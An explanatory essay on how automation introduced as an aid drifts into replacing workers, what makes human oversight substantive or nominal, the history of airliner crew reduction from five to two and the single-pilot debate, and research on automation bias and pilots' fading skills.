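# How automation introduced as an aid comes to replace people, and what happens to human oversight

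## What it means to assist, to replace and to oversee

Automation means having machines do work that people would otherwise do. Many automatic systems enter a workplace as aids. An autopilot holds a plane's altitude while the pilot handles the radio, a program flags suspicious posts for a moderator to judge, and a coding assistant proposes the next few lines. Some of these systems later do the work alone. The people who worked with them may leave or stay on as supervisors, and the organisation may still say a human is in charge long after that person has stopped affecting what happens. The supervisor's role is usually called human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does. Laws and company policies rely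 heavily on it as a safeguard, so it matters whether the supervision is real.

### Complements and substitutes

A complement is a tool that makes an hour of a person's work more valuable. A substitute does the work in the person's place and so reduces the need for that person. Looking at a tool isn't enough to tell which of the two it is, as some simple arithmetic shows.

A hypothetical company has ten content moderators, who read users' posts and decide which ones break the rules. Each reviews 100 posts a day, so the team reviews 1,000. The company then buys a tool that highlights the offending passage and looks up the relevant rule, and each moderator can now review 200 posts a day. If the volume stays at 1,000, the company needs only five moderators. At 2,000 it needs all ten, and at 3,000 it needs fifteen. The same tool complements the moderators in every case, because each can review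 twice as many posts in an hour, but at the original volume it also replaces half of them.

Whether the tool reduces the number of moderators depends on how much the volume of work grows when the work gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the tool halves the cost of reviewing a post and the elasticity is a constant ε. Volume then grows by a factor of 2^ε. Each moderator reviews twice as many posts, so the number of moderators changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1). A team of ten stays at ten if the elasticity is 1, shrinks to about seven if it is 0.5, and grows to twenty if it is 2.

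The cash machine is the standard real case. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, reports that the number of machines in the United States quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks, helped by deregulation, opened many more. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Autor warns against treating this as the normal outcome. A teller who could count money but couldn't sell would have done badly, and tellers became a smaller share of all American workers.

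Automation is harder on employment when the machine fills a position itself than when it makes a worker faster. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems and people compete for openings. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points; with elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI ended up with about a third of the work in each case. In the moderator example, an elasticity of 1.5 would have added jobs, because the tool only made people faster. The exact thresholds come from one simulation and are only a rough guide, but the difference between filling a position and speeding up a worker is real.

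A tool's effect on workers depends on its design as well as on demand. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two imagined tools for aircraft mechanics. One watches through a camera on the worker's hard hat and dictates each step, so that someone with no certificate can do the repair. The other takes photographs and diagnostic data from a trained mechanic and recommends which tests to run. Both tools assist the person doing the repair, but the first makes the mechanic's training worthless, and the paper predicts that mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second lets mechanics do more with their training, though it may also let novices compete for work that used to go to veterans.

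The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that nobody can reliably sort technologies this way in advance. A teaching aid might make good teachers more effective, or it might let many more people teach and so lower the pay of existing teachers. Gans is criticizing the policy advice in the mechanics paper, but his point also applies to any single workplace. Even if an employer sincerely promises at launch that a tool will only assist people, staff learn very little about how many of them the employer will want in three years.

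### The task, the job and the responsibility

Whether a machine has replaced a person depends on whether we mean the task, the job or responsibility for the result. A task is one piece of work, such as deciding whether a particular post is a threat. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays someone to do. A moderator, for example, also hears appeals, trains newcomers and notices when a new slur starts to spread. Responsibility for the result belongs to whoever has to answer for a wrong decision.

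People can lose the task, the job and the responsibility years apart. The company's software might take over judging spam in the first year while every moderator stays busy with appeals. The moderators' jobs might go in the third year. In the fifth, a manager's name might still be on every removal, or the company might have started telling angry users that "the system" decided. In the latter case, as far as those users can tell, the responsibility has gone too.

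Automation can also remove the skilled part of a job without eliminating the job. Autor's lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026) give the example of ride-hailing, where the expertise is no longer needed but the labour may remain. In accounting, by contrast, software takes over the supporting tasks and the accountant keeps the expert work.

Automation creates a problem when it takes over a task but leaves a person responsible for it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people answerable for harm they cannot prevent. People in that position seem to sense their lack of control. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants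 who had one.

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In their hospital example, a radiologist and an AI tool perform the task of looking for bleeding in a brain scan. A senior radiologist oversees them by auditing the diagnoses, and a safety officer does so by watching whether the tool's accuracy is slipping. One person can hold both roles, but somebody has to assign the oversight role explicitly, with enough training and time to do it, because a human's presence alone does not provide oversight.

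### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the machine act and can step in. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) studied how programmers set up AI agents that write and run code over many steps. It found human approval in 36 percent of the set-ups it examined, mostly where an action could destroy something, spend money or reach the outside world.

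Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop obscures more than it clarifies, and they replace it with a causal distinction. A person is in the loop if no decision is made without them, and on the loop if decisions are made by default but the person can change or stop them. An easy way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when a content moderator goes to lunch. The moderator was in the loop if posts pile up, and on it if posts are still removed at the usual rate.

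Engineers had a finer scale long before this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. At the lowest level the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Higher up it informs the human only if asked, and at the highest level it acts alone and ignores the human. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme by splitting the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The moderators' highlighting tool, for instance, is highly automated in analysing posts but leaves the choice of action to a person.

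Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, although it looks like any other step on this scale. Human review changes from a gate that work must pass through to a switch that can stop it. A distracted reviewer at level 5 holds up the work, which someone will notice, but at level 6 the same reviewer lets everything through and the day looks productive.

The scale's single dimension is another weakness. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises it for assuming that more automation must mean less human control, and proposes measuring the two separately. That seems right, because a system could delete spam on its own and still leave the moderators firmly in control if they set its threshold and can restore a day's deletions with one command.

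"On the loop" also covers very different amounts of control, depending on when the oversight happens. Baum and Laux distinguish watching live, reviewing afterwards, and setting limits beforehand. Reviewing logs afterwards can improve later decisions but can't change those already made. Their example is a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For emergency braking, the driver can at most adjust the sensitivity before setting out. A claim that "a human is in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies which decision it refers to.

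### What an overseer needs

Oversight is substantive when the reviewer has the information, skill, time, authority and motive to change the outcome. Nominal oversight exists on paper but rarely could change the outcome. For example, someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but provides only nominal oversight.

Sterz and colleagues give the most careful account of the difference. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions, all of which must hold:

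- **Causal power**: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access**: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control**: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which requires being awake, sober and able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to do the job properly.

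Ruth is an invented reviewer at the moderation company some years on. Software now proposes removals, and no post comes down until she approves. Her "reject" button works, so she has causal power. She cares about getting it right, so her intentions fit. But her screen shows each post without the conversation around it, so she lacks epistemic access when a joke between friends looks exactly like a threat. She also has a quota of 960 posts in an eight-hour shift, or thirty seconds each with no breaks. By the sixth hour her mind has wandered, and she is pressing "approve" before she reaches the end of the post. This is a failure of self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, though it is hardly a flaw in Ruth. They say much the same of anyone whose monitoring job is so dull that a normal person's attention would drift.

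Her good intentions don't make up for the two conditions she fails to meet. She is still an effective check on obvious spam early in the shift, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on context. The company could fix most of the problem by showing her the conversation and cutting the quota to 200, which would give her nearly two and a half minutes a post. It could also easily make things worse. If her rejections went into a queue that nobody read, she would have only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. If she had to file a report for each rejection but not for an approval, she might stop rejecting posts she had doubts about.

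The account's first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. By that standard, Ruth isn't responsible for the misread jokes, whatever the approval log records. Her employer plausibly is responsible, because it chose the screen and the quota.

The account explicitly leaves open how much knowledge or power is enough. It also reports a more basic objection from critics of oversight, that organisations often buy a system because it outperforms people and then appoint those same people to catch its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues would judge the arrangement by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe, which is harder to measure than a reviewer's working conditions but closer to the purpose of oversight.

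Even a well-placed reviewer can get worse with time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency means checking a machine less when it has been reliable so far, and according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided because a machine usually does it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI wears down the abilities needed to supervise it.

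### Announced replacement and drift

Suppose the moderation company decides that software should remove spam without anyone's approval. The company first runs the software alongside the moderators for two months and compares their decisions on the same posts. It sets the error rate it will accept, fixes a date for the change, tells staff and users, and names a manager who answers for the results and can switch the system off. People may still object to this replacement, but it has been tested and announced, so they know what is changing.

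Drift is a gradual move from complement to substitute that nobody decides on as a whole. In the version of the company that drifts, the tool doubles everyone's speed and the quota rises to 200. Two moderators leave, and the team copes without them. The software's suggestions look good, so the quota rises to 480 and later to 960. Then an engineer who is tired of backlogs changes a setting so that a removal goes ahead unless someone objects within a minute, which moves the reviewers from level 5 to level 6 in an afternoon. Each step has a sensible reason, but no one asks whether the software should moderate alone, and the company's policy page still says that a human reviews every removal.

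Automation can go from assisting people to replacing them without anyone being dismissed, so layoffs are an unreliable sign of replacement. In the low-elasticity runs of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, 21.6 fewer people ended up in work, and reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of them.

People sometimes plan a gradual reduction in human oversight. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) almost all described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move that person onto the loop later. One, speaking of the energy industry, said the next thing to work out would be how "we can incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system builds up.

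That plan could lead to replacement in stages or to drift. It is replacement in stages if someone writes down beforehand what evidence would justify each release and then checks for it. If confidence only means that nothing has gone visibly wrong lately, the result is drift, and a reviewer with thirty seconds per post is likely to miss the errors that should lower that confidence.

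## How airliner crews shrank to two, and why they have stayed there

A long-distance airliner of the late 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. An airliner today has two pilots at the controls, with relief pilots on the longest flights. The other three jobs disappeared one at a time. The flight engineer's went last, after a presidential inquiry settled the dispute over it. Manufacturers have since proposed going from two pilots to one, so far without success.

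### Three jobs leave the cockpit

The radio operator handled messages in Morse code, which carried further and more clearly than speech on early sets. Once voice radio worked over long distances, pilots talked to the ground themselves. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position over oceans from the stars and from radio signals. Doppler radar, and later inertial systems that calculate position from the aircraft's accelerations, did this automatically, and airlines largely stopped carrying navigators during the 1970s. Each job consisted mostly of one task, so airlines no longer needed a person for it once equipment could do that task.

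The flight engineer had a wider job, watching the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure from a separate panel. On American domestic routes, a regulator required the engineer. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) trace the history in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. Pan American began carrying mechanics in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. Douglas designed the four-engined DC-6, which entered service in 1947, with a cockpit for two. A series of accidents to four-engined aircraft then led President Truman to appoint an inquiry, and in 1948 a new rule required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Pilots and engineers had asked for a third crew member, but most manufacturers opposed one, and airlines argued that domestic flights no longer needed the engineer's work.

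In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. A manufacturer now had to propose a minimum crew and show that it could fly the aircraft safely, given each person's workload, their access to the controls and the kind of flying the aircraft would do. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots the same year. Douglas had put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and the indicators within view of both, and simplified other systems. On later aircraft, computers managed much of what the engineer had adjusted by hand, and screens displayed faults as they arose.

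### The third person on the 737

Certification set a minimum crew, and an airline could carry more. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but United's pilots wanted three. Federal arbitrators thought that two should eventually be enough but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 they required three on United's 737s for the length of the next union contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two, because Aloha flew in light traffic and fair weather.

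Frontier's pilots gave up the third cockpit position in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company decided to remove it, and a board created by President Carter ended the dispute in 1979 by getting both sides to accept two-person crews. United had to keep crews of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for Boeing's 757, agreed under union pressure to carry a third crew member on that aircraft.

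Jobs were at stake in some of the disputes over cockpit crews. In 1961 pilots and flight engineers fought over who would occupy the third seat, and the pilots won.

### The 1981 Task Force

The dispute came to a head over the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 with a digital flight guidance system. The FAA certified it for two pilots in August 1980, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, objected strongly. The FAA had no administrator in March 1981, so President Reagan gave three outsiders 120 days to consider the question. They were McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Drinkwater, who headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Leaf, an Air Force general and test pilot. They were also to advise on the coming 757 and 767. They rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe, and held ten days of public hearings,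 three of them for rebuttals.

ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third crew member gave an extra margin of safety when work piled up unpredictably, as it often did, though they didn't generally claim that two-person aircraft were unsafe. They said that automatic systems failed more than manufacturers admitted and sometimes added work, that crowded skies required a third person to watch for other aircraft, and that a pilot might fall ill. ALPA conceded that the third person might become unnecessary if conditions improved.

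Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots replied that the new systems were reliable and had removed the work that justified a flight engineer. They argued that a third crew member with little to do would get bored and distract the other two. If cabin announcements and company radio calls were overloading pilots, they said, the solution was to keep those tasks out of the cockpit.

McLucas and colleagues thought both sides were sincere. They also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews tended to think two were fine. Experienced pilots' opinions therefore can't easily settle the question, because pilots apparently came to trust the crew size they were used to.

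### What the accident records could settle

The Task Force built its own database of 230 accidents involving American scheduled passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
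| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on the 747 accounted for most of it. Three-person crews do better in the last row, which counts by the hour, because their flights were longer. The figures imply an average of about 1.8 hours, compared with just under an hour for two-person crews. The Task Force preferred to count departures, because most accidents happen near airports. It also compared 737s flown by two people with 737s flown by three, which is the fairest test available, and found no significant difference.

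The studies that each side had submitted had weaknesses. The FAA had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after removing accidents that the crew couldn't have influenced. When the Task Force applied the FAA's criteria consistently, it removed another 50 accidents, and the two-person rate was then slightly higher, not lower. Boeing's data were sound, but for most of the crew-related accidents in them, there was no evidence that crew size had mattered. ALPA had objected to Boeing's mixing of dissimilar aircraft, but then added propeller aircraft with a worse record to its own two-person group.

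Some evidence did favour a third person. In confidential reports that pilots filed voluntarily with NASA, two-person crews probably strayed from their assigned altitude significantly more often. When three-person crews reported a near-collision that someone had spotted in time, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases, about what would be expected if all three were equally good lookouts. But the Task Force declined to base a conclusion on these reports, because nobody had verified them and it often had to guess the crew size from the narrative.

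More seriously, the accident files described in detail what had happened but not why, and no investigator had considered crew size as even an indirect cause. The Task Force called the two safety records statistically indistinguishable, then judged two-person crews "at least as safe". The second claim is stronger, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. Still, two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, and if a third crew member had been preventing many accidents, the difference would probably have shown in the records.

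### Measuring the work

Certification relied on estimates of workload, because past accidents were of little use in judging aircraft that hadn't flown yet. The main method was task and time-line analysis. The manufacturer lists the actions that a flight requires, places them on a time line and works out how much of the available time they take up. If the actions in one minute take 45 seconds, the crew is busy for 75 percent of that minute. The manufacturer then compares the result with the result for an earlier aircraft that has a good record. Boeing compared the 757 and 767 with the 737.

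ALPA pointed out, and Douglas admitted, that the method counts visible actions and misses mental work. ALPA also objected to averaging. A crew that is busy for 20 seconds of one minute and 58 seconds of the next averages a comfortable 65 percent, though it has almost no time to spare in the second minute. These were good objections, but ALPA's own alternative was worse. It counted the duties listed in operating manuals, and many of those duties fall before takeoff or after landing, when there is usually no hurry.

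Douglas and the FAA had also flown the DC-9-80 as a "mini-airline". Their pilots flew realistic routes through busy airspace for three days in a row, with simulated failures and a simulated pilot collapse, and then rated the workload. All of them thought a crew of two was enough. ALPA found numerous pilot errors in the daily logs and asked how many there would be on a hard day.

The union wanted every new aircraft tested with both two and three people. The Task Force refused, arguing that training, personality and cockpit design affect performance so much that no practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size. It concluded that the opinions of test pilots and airline pilots might be the best available measure of workload. Yet it also remarked that pilots favoured the crew size they knew, which could bias those opinions.

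### The finding and its conditions

On July 2, 1981, the three members reported unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that the FAA had certified it properly, and that adding a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

They were more careful about the 757, the 767 and the European A310, which they said two people could "potentially" fly safely. Certification tests would have to provide the evidence, which didn't yet exist. The FAA was to hire people who understood software, put airline pilots on its certification teams and improve the way pilots rated workload. It was to test combinations of equipment failures, because airlines may legally dispatch an aircraft with some items out of order, including the automation that had justified removing the engineer. It was also to write the missing chapter on minimum crews in its flight-test guide. Very long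 flights would need relief crews.

Boeing had planned to certify the 767 for a crew of three in July 1982 and for a crew of two the following February. After the report, it reworked the cockpits of aircraft already built for three, and United put the 767 into service in 1982 with two pilots. Two-pilot crews became standard on new airliners, and accident rates kept falling over the following decades. Better engines, training and collision warnings contributed a lot to that decline, but removing the flight engineer looks like a success, since the change was openly debated and the predicted harm did not appear.

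### From two pilots to one

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps, which regulators call extended minimum-crew operations. Flying a whole trip with only one pilot on board is a separate and more distant idea. It would also need help from the ground and an aircraft that could cope if the pilot collapsed.

The case for one pilot in cruise is that existing automation already does most of the work in that phase, and new systems could reduce the remaining workload and monitor the pilot's condition. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest. If one pilot could rest while the other flew alone, some of those flights could operate with two. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires any such change to be at least as safe as current operations.

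The unions' case has become simpler since 1981. Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, argues in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that a second pilot catches the first one's mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and can take over if the first collapses. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union calls the proposal cost-cutting "dressed up as progress". The unions have jobs to protect, as they did in 1981, but Ambrosi's three claims are specific enough to test.

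In a study for EASA, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) started from a description of how two pilots handle a flight today. They then worked out what would change in 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, if one pilot were away resting. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures. The resting pilot's absence was to last 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

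The hardest problem was noticing that the lone pilot had become incapacitated. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a person in the next seat. Eye trackers may not work well with sunglasses or in poor light. Software that looks for illogical inputs has nothing to check during a cruise in which the pilot makes no inputs. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and cargo flights may have no flight attendants. Falling asleep is a more common danger. Eighty percent of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

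A second pilot who is woken to help can stay groggy for up to 35 minutes, and several participants thought it unrealistic to make a captain sit out an emergency until this sleep inertia passed. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average and the lone pilot can't leave the seat.

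Cross-checking was the other large gap. In the A350 experiment, one pilot handling a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. The researchers thought software could check some predictable actions, but not every decision.

Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest period, a result that did not count against the idea. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

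The study concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated, but it did not show that one pilot is dangerous. Equal safety was hard to demonstrate partly because manufacturers hadn't disclosed details of the systems they were developing. One of those systems might solve a problem on the study's list, but a regulator can hardly give credit for equipment that its researchers haven't seen. The study also expected little economic benefit unless regulators lengthened pilots' permitted duty hours, and it found no sign that they would.

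The Task Force and EASA both faced uncertain evidence but reached opposite conclusions, partly because they had different amounts of experience to draw on. Two-person jets had been flying passengers for about 15 years by 1981, whereas airlines had no comparable experience with long single-pilot cruises. I think the job of the crew member being removed mattered more.

Machines and the two remaining pilots could take over the flight engineer's tasks, and the pilots could still monitor each other. The second pilot's most important task is to check the first, and nobody has yet built anything that can replace the second pilot in that role.

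### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

European and American rules still require two pilots on large airliners. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had postponed its decision from 2027. After the study, EASA said it would concentrate on a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and lightens their work, and that this equipment must first be proven in normal two-pilot flights. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected Airbus's Dragonfly automation project to stay at the research stage for some years.

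Neither side considers the matter settled. The international pilots' federation welcomed the study but called it "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. In September 2026, EASA was moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In December, the ITF, a global federation of transport unions, brought cabin crew, controllers and engineers into the pilots' campaign against single-pilot cruising.

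### What forced an open decision

The legal minimum crew probably did the most to keep two pilots in the cockpit. The number of pilots appears in an aircraft's certified operating limits and its flight manual, so reducing it requires an application, evidence and an official's signature. Nobody can reduce it in an afternoon by changing a setting, as the engineer at the moderation company did. In Europe, a change to the general two-pilot rule would also go through public consultation, under the terms set out in EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*.

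Because pilots were organised, they had the money and expertise to examine the manufacturers' figures. The Task Force rejected most of ALPA's conclusions but said the union had performed a public service, and several of the Task Force's recommendations address ALPA's complaints. Union power also kept a third person on United's 737s for more than a decade, with no measurable safety benefit.

Public hearings seem to have mattered less. The EASA study consulted pilots' associations, airlines and manufacturers, but Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, says the project avoided social media and outside conferences because the subject was so sensitive. Even so, the agency published the findings and the two-pilot rule stayed in place.

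A legal minimum can fail if regulators grant exceptions and then stop monitoring them. In 1984 the FAA began letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that it had certified for two, subject to conditions on training and checks. It reasoned that no data showed any loss of safety and that the exemptions would produce useful data. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that an in-depth review forty years later found incomplete training records, improper checks and some falsified documents. These jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations that were certified under different rules and also flown by one pilot. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, so heavier use might explain some of the gap. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two business-aviation groups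 had asked to see the data. The agency ended the exemptions in September 2026.

Minimum-crew rules set how many pilots sit in the cockpit, but not how much of the flying they do. The Task Force found that automation on the DC-9-80 had changed the number of the pilots' tasks but not their nature. However, it agreed with ALPA that the pilot's role would probably change significantly over the next 20 years, and no rule required a hearing on that change.

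## Pilots as monitors of automation, 1983 to 2026

The two pilots left in the cockpit came to spend less of each flight handling the controls and more supervising the automated systems that flew the plane. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published a five-page paper on the problems this kind of change creates. People who study automation still use it as a starting point.

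### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. In Bainbridge's argument, a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that generally includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

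Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

Operators also need to know how the process behaves. People learn this by acting on the process and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. Operators must know the current state of the process too. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator just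 called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments from around 1950 showed that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep watching it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Worse, a company usually installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

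Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings normal until it can't compensate any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also wanted operators to control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or to practise in simulators if managers dismissed that idea. But operators can't use a simulator to practise for a fault that nobody has imagined. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

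Bainbridge still saw benefits in automation. She cited research in which an autopilot improved performance in a busy simulated cockpit, and concluded that computers help most when the workload is high.

### Missing failures and following bad advice

Bainbridge's paper reported no new experiments. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested its claim about monitoring. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

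After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently regardless of the system's reliability, so boredom can't explain the result. People with other work to do seem to have moved their attention away from a system whose behaviour wasn't changing. Pilots nearly always have other work to do. Half-hour sessions can't show how well someone with nothing else to do would monitor on a ten-hour flight.

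In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on what people do when an automated aid is wrong. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew a simplified simulation containing 100 events that required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right.

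The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of those recommendations, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors. They thought it was about 82 percent reliable both in announcing events and in recommending responses, when the actual figure for each was about 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

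Experienced pilots behave similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire.

A second experiment in Skitka's report is relevant to the case for two pilots. In it, 144 students did the same kind of task alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Telling people they had to verify each recommendation didn't help, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong recommendations followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. The second student also had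 arithmetic problems to solve and was only a rough stand-in for a copilot. Still, a copilot who is good at catching the captain's mistakes may trust the same screen the captain does. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also found automation bias in teams and in experts, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it.

### Which skills fade

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

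The 16 pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. They first flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer. They strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed the assigned speed by more than ten knots on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only two said they practised this kind of flying at least sometimes.

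The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one made no significant error.

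The experimenters also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument faults, then created those faults. When one altimeter gave false readings, 12 pilots drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

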